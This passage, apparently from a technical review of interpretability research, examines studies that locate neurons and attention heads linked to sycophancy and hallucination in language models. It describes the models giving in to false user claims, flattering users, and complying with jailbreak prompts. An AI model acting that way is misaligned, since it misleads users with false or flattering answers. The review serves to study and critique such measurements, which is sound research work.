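In the challenge test, the model answered a factual question correctly, then the user asked "Are you sure?" and proposed a wrong answer. Before ablation, for example, the model apologised for saying that humans have 46 chromosomes and changed its answer to 48. After ablation, it said it was absolutely sure and repeated 46. The unaltered model gave in on 11 of the 30 questions and the ablated model on none, although with so few questions the ablated model's true rate of giving in could still be as high as 10%.

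Liu and colleagues attribute both effects to second-guessing and say the outcome depends on where the false claim appears. If it is in the user's question, second-guessing leads the model to correct it. If the user makes the claim after the model has answered correctly, second-guessing makes the model doubt its own answer. Ablating the neurons removes the second-guessing, so the model stops giving in to false claims but also stops correcting them.

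However, the researchers selected these neurons for their effect on "No" relative to "Yes", so removing them should make "Yes" more likely. "Yes" accepts a false claim when the user says "The capital of France is London, right?", but defends the original answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" A general shift towards "Yes" would therefore produce both results without any mechanism for second-guessing. Asking "Did you get that wrong?" would separate the two explanations, because a model that had stopped doubting itself should say no, while one that merely favoured "Yes" would tend to say yes.

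With ten neurons ablated, the model began its reply to the question about France by agreeing, but then said that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris the capital of France. Liu and colleagues call this a "dual voice" and take it as a sign that ablation breaks a template from RLHF and leaves knowledge from pre-training intact. They don't explain how they scored the 200 answers. If they judged them by their openings, the fall to 0% could include many answers that still gave the right fact. The same problem complicated the refusal results.

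As further evidence, the paper reports that the gap between the scores for "No" and "Yes" was strongly negative a few tokens into the answer and then became positive. Those scores are hard to interpret mid-sentence, where neither word is a natural continuation. The result when the user challenges the model is more secure, because the quoted answers differ in the fact they give, not only in their first word.

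### Two neurons whose effects do not add up

Liu and colleagues also removed the ten neurons one at a time, in order of rank, and counted how many of 16 false premises the model still corrected.

| Neurons removed | Corrections out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 to 4 | 9 |
| 5 to 10 | 4 |

Most of the fall comes in two steps, when the researchers remove the second neuron (in layer 18) and the fifth (in layer 14). Removing only the first neuron changes the answer to one prompt, and removing only the second changes two. Removing both changes five answers, although it would change at most three if the effects added up. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons act together, and compare the steps to a phase transition.

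Counting changed answers can make neurons seem to interact when their effects only add. Suppose the model corrects the user whenever the gap is above zero, and on one prompt the gap is +1.0. Two neurons each contribute 0.6. Removing either leaves a gap of +0.4, so the model still corrects the user. Removing both leaves −0.2, so it agrees, even though the two contributions add exactly. To show that neurons interact, researchers would have to compare the fall in the gap after removing both with the sum of the separate falls. This kind of comparison in the paper's appendix was inconclusive for Qwen3.5-2B because the effects of single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise.

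Because of the same threshold, the size of each step depends on the order in which the neurons are removed. Removing the fifth neuron changed five answers after four others had been removed, but it might have changed none if it had been removed first.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on five random sets of 8 prompts drawn from the 16. On average, the model corrected 5.6 prompts before ablation, 1.8 with two neurons removed and none with five removed. These figures can't come from the same measurements as the table, where the model corrects 14 of 16 prompts, because any set of 8 would then contain at least six that it corrects. Another table in the paper puts the starting figure at 12 of 16, which would allow an average of 5.6. Both versions of the test show a sharp drop after two neurons are removed, but the exact position and size of the steps are uncertain.

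### Amplification as a repair

Ablation fixes one fault but causes another, so Liu and colleagues suggest amplifying the neurons to improve correction without retraining. Doubling the activations of ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B raised corrections from 103 to 176 out of 200. In Qwen3-4B, the gain was smaller on prompts less closely related to those used to select the neurons: 31 percentage points on the original 16 prompts, 28 on 50 new ones and 14 on the 200 from TruthfulQA. Multiplying the activations by five instead of two made the answers less coherent.

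All these prompts contain false premises, so a model that answered "No" to everything would get a perfect score. The test would need an equal number of true statements to show that the amplified model can tell true from false. Doubling neuron C in the earlier three-neuron example caused the same problem.

If the second-guessing explanation is right and these neurons make a model doubt its own correct answers, doubling them should also make it give in more often when challenged. Liu and colleagues report no challenge test with amplified neurons, so the rise to 88% shows that the neurons can increase correction, but not that doubling them makes the model less sycophantic overall.

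### Weaker effects in larger models

With 50 neurons ablated, Qwen3-4B still gave in on 16.7% of questions and hedged its replies with openings such as "I understand your confusion, but". Liu and colleagues infer that more components contribute to sycophancy in this model. In nine models from four families, ablating 200 neurons reduced the gap between "No" and "Yes" by 5% (SmolLM3-3B) to 81% (Qwen2.5-7B). Llama-3.2-3B still corrected all 16 false premises after its gap fell by 30%.

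The paper also reports that larger Qwen models resist sycophancy more strongly, measured by how much the gap differs between false and correct premises. By that measure, Qwen3-4B is about five times as resistant as Qwen3.5-2B (13.1 against 2.6). Yet Qwen3-4B gave in to 60% of challenges, while Qwen3.5-2B gave in to 36.7%. Recognising a false premise in a question and standing by an answer under pressure therefore seem to be different abilities, at least in these two models.

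### Retraining a small share of the weights

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) retrained the neurons linked to sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B instead of switching them off. They trained a linear probe to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, using features from existing sparse autoencoders for several MLP layers, and then translated the probe's weights back into the model's own coordinates. They selected the coordinates with the largest weights, about 3% of the total, and froze the rest of the model. They then trained the selected parts on prompts in which a user pressed a false belief, paired with answers that did not defer to it.

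These are probably not MLP neurons in the sense used elsewhere in this literature. The translated probe has the same shape as the input to an MLP layer, so it has one entry per residual stream coordinate rather than one per hidden unit. If the selected entries are coordinates, the training changed how every hidden unit in the chosen layers reads from and writes to those few coordinates. This affects a small share of the weights, but it isn't limited to a few neurons.

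The main results come from three sets of questions in which the model chooses between a sycophantic and a neutral answer. The table shows how often it chose the sycophantic one.

| Subject | Gemma-2-2B, before → after | Gemma-2-9B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3% → 50.0% | 98.6% → 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% → 50.2% | 98.7% → 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% → 79.6% | 74.2% → 86.1% |

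The paper's text describes an improvement on all three, but sycophancy about politics increased in both models. On the Syco-Bench benchmark, both models mirrored the user's position less but accepted delusional statements more readily.

The smaller model's two scores near 50% could mean that it ignored the user's opinion, or that it had lost the ability to choose and was guessing. O'Brien and colleagues warn that training so few weights can make a model forget what it knew, but they report no test of general ability, which would help to distinguish these cases.

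They also repeated the procedure with a probe trained directly on activations, without the sparse autoencoders. Its largest weights differed strongly from those of the first probe, but the retrained 2B model still scored 50.3%, 54.0% and 86.4% on the three subjects, close to the results in the table. If two different selections produce similar behaviour, the training examples may matter more than which weights are retrained. Retraining a random 3% would test this.

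### Attention heads that carry the user's opinion

Genadi and colleagues found that attention heads were the best place to intervene. They trained probes on conversations in which the model did or did not give in, then used the probes' directions to steer the model away from sycophancy. The table shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
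| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Steering MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction in MLP output | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Probes on MLP layers detected sycophancy with up to 97% accuracy in Gemma, but steering along their directions worked no better than steering along random ones. The attention heads had a clear effect in Llama, but in Gemma the 6-point fall was only slightly larger than the 4-point rise caused by a random direction. These results don't conflict with the ablations in Qwen3.5-2B, because Genadi and colleagues steered the combined output of an MLP layer rather than testing individual neurons, and could have missed a few influential ones.

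The selected heads attend mainly to the user's objection and to the model's own apology. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined more closely how a user's opinion affects the model's answer in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong when the user endorsed a wrong option. They then copied the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, from the run without an opinion into the run with one.

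A change in the answer could reflect only the mechanism that selects an option. A control tested this by swapping the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without introducing an opinion. Copying began to restore the original letter only at layer 17 in the control, compared with about layer 12 in the run with an opinion. The opinion therefore influences the final token several layers before the model selects an answer.

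A small set of attention heads in these earlier layers carries the user's opinion. Ablating them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely reduced accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. The sycophancy neurons in Qwen3-4B lie in layers 20 to 35 of 36, so they could act on information that attention has already delivered. Nobody has tested the heads and the neurons together in one model.

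### Is there one behaviour to localise?

The heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues found respond to more than one phrasing. They compared the ten most influential early heads across different kinds of prompt. Eight of the ten stayed the same when the questions had no answer options, when the user's opinion came after the model's first answer, and when the user described an answer without naming it. Only four stayed the same when the user expressed doubt without proposing an alternative. Several of the other heads active in that case encoded the model's original correct answer, which suggests that they help to suppress it.

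The challenge in the Qwen3.5-2B experiment combined both kinds of pressure, because the user asked "Are you sure?" and also proposed a wrong answer. The 20 neurons might therefore affect the response to doubt, to the proposed answer or to both. Testing each kind of message separately would show which.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by apparent motive in *Gotta Catch them all*. They used system prompts to make Gemma-2-9B agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict in 948 social situations. A classifier given only the answers identified the type with 57.8% accuracy, while probes on the model's activations separated the types perfectly from layer 14 onwards. However, the system prompts differed between types, so the probes could have been detecting their wording. A probe still reached 96.7% without the system prompts, but in that test the situations also differed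 in wording. The researchers acknowledge that the separation may reflect such regularities in the text.

According to the paper's abstract, the three types rely on distinct attention circuitry, but the detailed results show mostly shared heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other types, and none was specific to either of the other two. The types also shared a dominant direction. Adding type-specific directions to neutral runs reproduced much of the behaviour for warmth and approval-seeking, but removing them had little effect. The neutral model's activations were closest to the conflict-avoiding type, so Jain and colleagues suggest that RLHF leaves models in that state by default. The experiment didn't include a comparison with the base model, so it can't show that RLHF was responsible.

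Flattery may be more clearly a separate behaviour. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that agreeing with a false claim and praising the user are functionally distinct behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites a survey in which experts consistently recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours. A neuron selected for its effect on "No" and "Yes" is unlikely to explain why a model calls a mediocre essay brilliant.

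These results suggest that sycophancy is several related behaviours with some shared components. Anyone who claims to have found "the sycophancy neurons" therefore needs to specify the kind of pressure and the kind of response they mean.

### What a successful edit must preserve

Refusing to change an answer is good only when the answer is right, so Ma and colleagues measure two behaviours separately. Unsupported yielding is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects without evidence, and rational updating is correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B yielded in 70.5% of cases and updated in 60.7%, while Qwen3-8B yielded in 17.1% and updated in 53.7%.

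They then used DPO to train four models not to yield to the user. This reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also made at least one measure of updating worse. The largest decline in updating was in Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, where updating fell by about 50 points and yielding by 33. In Qwen3-8B, which had rarely yielded before, the training increased yielding on all four datasets. Training on both goals together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations some measures still improved while others got worse.

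Ma and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the balance between the right and wrong answers after the user's message. The top 50 neurons for yielding and the top 50 for updating overlapped by 38% to 90%, compared with less than 0.03% for random sets. Copying the top 5,000 components from runs with the user's message into runs without it reproduced 63% to 85% of the shift on one dataset. The researchers note that this shows involvement in each behaviour separately, not that the two share a mechanism.

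The overlap may also be inflated. Both rankings compare a conversation that has a second user message with one that doesn't, so neurons that respond to any second message could appear on both lists. Both rankings use the same measure, which favours neurons that help choose between answers for any reason. Repeating the ranking with a neutral second message would show how much of the overlap is specific to changing the answer.

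Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the behaviours by steering. They removed the part of each behaviour's direction that it shared with the other's. Before this change, 5 of 36 settings improved both measures of updating without increasing yielding, and afterwards 10 did. But because the test set had only 120 questions, many of the gains amount to a few answers.

Their distinction gives a fuller test for the edits to Qwen3.5-2B, where Liu and colleagues measured only some of the relevant cases:

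| Situation | Desired response | Neurons ablated | Neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states something false | Correct it | 51.5% → 0% | 52% → 88% |
| User states something true | Agree | Not reported | Not reported |
| User challenges a correct answer without evidence | Keep the answer | 63.3% → 100% | Not reported |
| User gives evidence against a wrong answer | Change the answer | Not reported | Not reported |

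The last row matters most for the ablated model. It now replies "Yes, I am absolutely sure" when a user challenges a correct answer, and it may do the same when the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues could check this by asking it questions that it first answers incorrectly, then giving it a reliable source with the right answer.

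## Hallucination and over-compliance: a neuron claim re-examined

When a model gives in to a mistaken user or invents an answer, it may be supplying what the user seems to want. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes both behaviours to the same small set of neurons. It reports that these neurons predict hallucinations (plausible but false answers), that amplifying them makes models too compliant in general, and that they exist before instruction and preference training. Later studies confirm that a few neurons can predict false answers, but give much weaker support to the claim that these particular neurons cause those answers.

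### Choosing neurons that predict false answers

Gao and colleagues began with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They left out questions that drew responses such as "I don't know". They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that gave the model's answer.

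At those words, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output:

cᵢ = |mᵢvᵢ| / |MLP(x)|

The bars stand for the length of a vector. A length is never negative, so the measure shows how active a neuron is but not what it promotes or suppresses.

Gao and colleagues used these contributions to train a classifier that estimates the probability of a false answer as σ(θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + …). They added an L1 penalty, proportional to |θ₁| + |θ₂| + …, which sets most of the weights θᵢ to exactly zero. The classifier had to distinguish false answers from both true answers and the surrounding words, which excluded neurons that are active regardless of the text. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

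The table shows how often the classifier was right. The figures in brackets are the results for the same number of random neurons. Half of the test answers were false, so guessing would score 50%. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

| | Share of MLP neurons | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
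| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81% (61%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The sets range from about 9 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to about 240 in Gemma-3-27B. They predict hallucination better than random neurons in every case except Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the classifier did worse than guessing. They also work on biomedical questions, although the classifier was trained only on general-knowledge questions. Random neurons score above 50% in almost every case too, so some of the information is available throughout the network.

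### From false answers to compliance

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance:

- accepting a false premise, for instance by describing a cat's feathers
- adopting false information supplied in the prompt
- abandoning a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right"
- giving harmful information in response to a jailbreak prompt

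Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average increase was about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 7 to 9 points over the whole range. The rise was sometimes uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a general tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is false or unsafe. They see hallucination as one result, because the model answers when it should admit that it doesn't know.

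The way Gao and colleagues selected the neurons doesn't support the over-compliance interpretation more than others. The classifier learned to separate true answers from false ones, and in both cases the model had complied with the request. Neurons that respond to obscure subjects, or to the model's own uncertainty, could also have been selected. The case for over-compliance therefore depends on the scaling results, but Gao and colleagues describe no test in which they scaled random neurons by the same factors.

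Some of the results also have other explanations. In the false-premise test, GPT-4o judged whether the model had corrected the premise, so an answer made incoherent by strong amplification could count as compliant. In the test with false information, the prompt included an instruction to answer from the supplied text, so a model that used the false information was doing as instructed.

### Are the neurons older than preference training?

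Gao and colleagues next applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base version of each model. The classifiers' AUC was well above 0.5, which is chance level, for all six models on all three datasets of real questions, and above 0.86 for both Mistral models on TriviaQA.

Gao and colleagues also ranked all neurons by how much their weights had changed between the base and instruct versions, from 0 for the largest change to 1 for the smallest. In Mistral-Small, the H-neurons had an average rank of 0.97, so their weights had changed less than those of almost all other neurons. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were above 0.58, where 0.5 would mean no difference from other neurons. They conclude that the H-neurons arise in pre-training, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true, and that later training largely preserves them.

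If this is right, looking for what preference training changed could miss part of the explanation. The change score that Chen and colleagues used to find safety neurons would be low for a neuron whose activation stayed the same, even if the behaviour depended on it. An inherited tendency to comply would also fit Liu and colleagues' view that preference training works against habits from pre-training.

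However, being able to predict a base model's behaviour from these neurons doesn't show that they affect its answers, since neuron B in the three-neuron example would pass the same test. Stable weights don't show this either, because preference training can make an inherited neuron more or less active without changing its weights, as DPO did with GPT-2's toxic neurons. Scaling the H-neurons in the base models would have shown whether these neurons already promoted false answers, but Gao and colleagues didn't do this.

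The evidence of inheritance is stronger for a related behaviour. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how Gemma 2 models respond to questions about unknown people, films, cities and songs. Using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, they found one direction that is active mainly for names the model recognises and another for names it doesn't. Adding the "unknown" direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline almost every question, and removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction could make the chat model invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist.

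Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. Their evidence is causal, although the added vectors had about twice the norm of the residual stream, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The result concerns directions, so it doesn't show that chat training also repurposed the H-neurons. It also doesn't extend to every kind of refusal, since Du and colleagues found that a base model's direction for refusing harmful requests had little effect in the instruct model.

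### Do different questions lead to the same neurons?

If one fixed set of neurons produces hallucinations, searches on different questions should find mostly the same neurons. Gao and colleagues tested whether their classifier worked on new datasets, but not whether a new search would select the same neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), using Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open (a set of web questions).

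The neurons still predicted hallucination. In Gemma, four to nine neurons gave an AUC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say the first two results exceed the originals, but they compare AUC with accuracy, a different measure. Their accuracy on TriviaQA, averaged over true and false answers, was 71%, while Gao and colleagues reported 77% for the same model.

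The choice of neurons was much less stable. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. With an L1 penalty, the choice between such neurons is almost arbitrary. If two neurons always have the same activation, a weight of 1 on either neuron, or 0.5 on each, gives the same prediction and the same penalty, because the absolute weights add up to 1 in every case. Small chance variations in the data therefore determine which neuron the classifier keeps. A penalty on squared weights (L2) would be 1 for the single neuron but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the pair, so it favours spreading the weight across both. When Cavus and colleagues switched to an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones.

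They then compared the sets of 10, 8 and 4 neurons from the three datasets. The overlap score is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. The last column shows how well a classifier trained on one dataset predicted false answers on the other.

| Datasets | Shared neurons | Overlap score | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and BioASQ | 4 | 0.29 | 0.87 from TriviaQA, 0.63 from BioASQ |
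| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | 1 | 0.08 | 0.72 from TriviaQA, 0.68 from NQ-Open |
| BioASQ and NQ-Open | 0 | 0 | 0.65 from BioASQ, 0.81 from NQ-Open |

No neuron appeared in all three sets. Four shared neurons is still far more than chance would produce, since random sets of 10 and 8 of Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data from a single dataset, the average overlap was only 0.45 to 0.69, so we shouldn't expect the scores to be close to 1. By that standard, TriviaQA and BioASQ lead to fairly similar sets.

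The BioASQ and NQ-Open classifiers use no neurons in common, yet each predicts false answers on the other dataset. Low overlap therefore doesn't imply separate mechanisms, because different neurons can carry the same information. Different neurons can also have the same effect. Yavuz asked small models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question about the main character into the two-step question often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

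Cavus and colleagues say that their results "refine rather than refute" the original claim. The selected neurons represent a larger group with similar activity, and finding them doesn't show that hallucination is located in them. But the test is narrow, because all three datasets consist of short factual questions.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested a wider range of tasks in five models. Their classifiers had an average AUC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.56 on other subjects, and they conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons. But in several of their tasks the model has to choose a label, such as whether code is vulnerable, and they count any wrong choice as a hallucination. A classifier could then learn which label the model tends to choose wrongly, and that knowledge would be useless for another task.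 The classifiers transferred best between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to similar reasoning, but these were also the only two multiple-choice tasks.

### Do the neurons cause false answers?

Cavus and colleagues also repeated the scaling, this time measuring how often the model answered factual questions correctly.

| Correct answers | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
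|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons switched off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Switching the neurons off had a statistically significant effect in both models, and Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. The comparison with random neurons is less convincing. In Gemma, the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only 1 point more than the random ones. In MedGemma, the random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as the selected ones, though in the opposite direction.

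Accuracy also fell, although switching off neurons that promote false answers should raise it. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues also selected neurons with negative weights, which are more active when the answer is true. Another is that they counted refusals as wrong. If the altered model admitted ignorance more often, its score would fall even though it was hallucinating less, as the over-compliance account predicts. Counting refusals and false answers separately would settle this.

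Two other studies found no clear effect on accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three models, and the share of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested four models on medical questions. Changing selected neurons in one layer altered the output by 0.4 points more than changing random neurons, a difference compatible with zero, and none of their 16 comparisons was significant. Some of these comparisons included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, so they could have missed a modest effect. For prediction, 500 random neurons from the same layer did about as well as the selected ones.

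Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) report a positive result for a narrower kind of error, false details in citations. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, they asked models to list academic references from memory and checked each author, title, venue, year and identifier. To choose neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, they combined L1 and L2 penalties and kept neurons that the procedure selected repeatedly, which reduces the arbitrariness that Cavus and colleagues criticise. Amplifying these neurons increased errors and suppressing them reduced errors, while ablating random neurons did not bring the same improvement. Yet classifiers trained to detect errors in one field, such as authors, were close to chance on the others, which suggests that false details do not share one internal signal even within a single reference.

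The broader claim about compliance remains largely untested. Cavus and colleagues, Vaddi and Vaddi, and Vankadaru and colleagues all measured factual accuracy, whereas Gao and colleagues' main causal result concerned false premises, misleading text, sycophancy and harmful requests. A direct test would be to select neurons separately for each of these four behaviours, then scale each set and measure the effect on the other three behaviours. This would be more informative than counting shared neurons, because two sets with no neurons in common could still control the same tendency.

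## Where preference training changes the network

A neuron whose weights stay stable, as those of the H-neurons do, can still behave differently after training, because its input comes from other parts of the network that training may have changed. The weights that training altered, the activity that changed as a result and the components whose ablation changes the model's behaviour can therefore be in different parts of the network.

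Researchers have tried to locate the effects of training by copying parts of a tuned model into its earlier version. Depending on what they copied, they found the effects in early MLP neurons, in a middle layer or at a few tokens of the prompt. These results don't necessarily conflict, but most concern instruction tuning or narrow fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about preference training.

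### Weights, activity and behaviour

Suppose training changes only one attention head, in layer 10. Before training, the head adds nothing to the residual stream at the end of a harmful prompt. After training, it adds a vector that raises the activation of neuron N in layer 30 from 0 to 4. N's value vector promotes refusal, so the model now refuses.

| Test | Components it identifies |
|---|---|
| Comparing weights before and after training | The head |
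| Comparing activity before and after training | The head, N and anything else that responds to the head's output |
| Ablating components in the tuned model | The head and N |
| Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model | The head and N |
| Copying weights from the tuned model into the base model | The head |

A researcher who compared weights would find the head, while one who ablated only neurons would find N. Each finding would be correct but would cover only part of the route. Most experiments on refusal and sycophancy neurons ablate components in a finished model, so they can't show which weights training changed.

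### Attention weights in Qwen2.5-7B

Liu and colleagues believe that refusal in Qwen2.5-7B works much like this example. They compared the weights of the base and instruct versions, counting only differences above a threshold they call the salience floor. All of these differences were in the attention layers, and none involved the 50 neurons they had identified. They conclude that the neurons already existed in the base model and that training changed attention so that it routes safety signals through them.

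The result for the 50 neurons adds nothing to the result for the attention layers. If no MLP weight passed the threshold, no MLP neuron could count as changed, and the result would have been the same for 50 random neurons. The conclusion therefore depends on the threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give.

A made-up example shows how much the threshold can matter. Training changes 1,000 attention weights by 0.0012 each and 7,000 MLP weights by 0.0009 each. With a threshold of 0.0010, all the counted changes are in attention, but with a threshold of 0.0008, 87.5% are in the MLP layers. The MLP layers account for about 80% of the total squared change regardless of the threshold. Small changes can also matter in practice, as they did when Lee and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2.

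Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that the 50 neurons account for only part of what training added to the refusal gap. The gap is about +4 in the base model and +16 in the instruct model, a difference of 12. Ablating the 50 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B lowers the gap by 57%, or about 9 units if it starts at 16. If these neurons accounted for the whole increase, ablating them should have removed roughly 12 units or more. Liu and colleagues also estimate that many more neurons are involved in this model, 284 compared with 37 in Qwen3-4B.

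A count of weights above an unstated threshold can't establish that attention reroutes signals through existing neurons, but the idea is still plausible. It would explain how the neurons most active on harmful prompts can differ between a base model and its instruct version, as Herring and colleagues found, without large changes to the neurons themselves.

### Copying weights into the base model

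In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged weight changes by their effect instead of their size. They copied the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron at a time from an instruct model into its base version and ran the altered model on the same prompt. They tested three pairs of Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as answering in capital letters or avoiding commas.

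For each instruction, they calculated a direction in the instruct model's residual stream by subtracting the average activity without the instruction from the average activity with it. A component's score is

score = (s(patched) − s(base)) / (s(instruct) − s(base))

where s is the similarity between this direction and the residual stream at a chosen layer. If s is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the instruct model and 0.3 after the copy, the score is 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. A component whose weights did not change scores zero, however much it contributes to the behaviour.

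The researchers also copied activations between the same models, and the two methods identified different components. For the capital-letters instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had larger effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons store much of what training added to the weights, the middle heads collect and pass on the resulting signal, and later neurons turn it into words.

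Tracing the neurons that feed the 20 most important heads provides further evidence. On average, weight patching had also identified about 35% of these neurons, and 54% to 57% for the best-matching head. Ranking neurons by their input weights alone also matched the full ranking better than ranking them by their value vectors alone. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that DPO changes activations while leaving value vectors almost the same.

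The score is biased towards early components because the chosen layer was in the middle or later part of the network, and neurons after that layer can't affect what the score measures. Sun and colleagues tested later neurons separately, by their effect on the next-token prediction, and found that these neurons were also necessary and could restore much of the behaviour. A high score for early components therefore shows where the signal starts, but is little evidence of how much of the tuned behaviour depends on later changes.

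Another limitation is that copying each neuron's weights individually is slow. The researchers therefore screened most neurons with an estimate based on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the score.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to test every neuron exactly | 25 hours | 5.6 days | 20 days |
| Time for the estimate | 6 seconds | 5 seconds | 28 seconds |
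| Agreement on the top 1,000 neurons | 80% | 53% | 49% |

In the two larger models, the estimate missed about half of the neurons that the exact test ranked highest.

The behaviour was also spread across many components. Copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models restored a substantial part of their ability to follow the instructions, but 5% of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is about 23,000. Neurons selected for one instruction helped mainly with that instruction.

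Unlike Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found that the average weight change, relative to the size of the original weights, was larger in MLP layers than in attention. It was especially large in the weights that control the neurons' gates. The two studies used different models and measures, so both results could be correct. Weight patching could resolve the question for Qwen2.5-7B. If Liu and colleagues are right, copying all the instruct model's attention weights into the base model should produce most of the additional refusals, and copying the weights of the 50 neurons should produce almost none.

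### Copying a whole layer

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied activations one layer at a time between the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The test used 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked one answer as better. For each pair, Chaudhury measured the model's preference as

log p(better answer) − log p(worse answer)

Copying the instruct model's activations into the base model increased this difference, mostly in the middle layers. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised in a small part of the network. Here, "localised" refers to the activity at one depth, which includes everything the earlier layers have computed, so a peak at layer 8 wouldn't mean that training had changed layer 8.

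The weak effect of late layers is surprising. If the copy replaces the whole residual stream at every token, copying the last layer should make the base model behave almost exactly like the instruct model, because only the final normalisation and the conversion to token scores remain. A small effect there would suggest that the two models barely differ on this measure, or that the copy covered less than the whole stream. If the models barely differ, a large effect in the middle layers can't come simply from transferring what the instruct model learned.

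Chaudhury also used LASSO, a regression with the same L1 penalty as the H-neuron classifier, to predict the effect of patching from how far the two models' activations differed in each layer. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient. It was −0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 predicted a smaller gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this layer carries the benefit of training. Differences in neighbouring layers are also likely to be closely correlated, so the choice of layer 8 over layer 7 or 9 may be nearly arbitrary.

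A further test kept only the four main components of the instruct model's activations at layer 9 and gave an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury infers that alignment occupies only a few directions. But the components came from the instruct model's activations, not from the difference between the instruct and base models, so they may mostly describe activity that both models share. Repeating the test with four components of the base model's activations would show how much of the effect is due to training.

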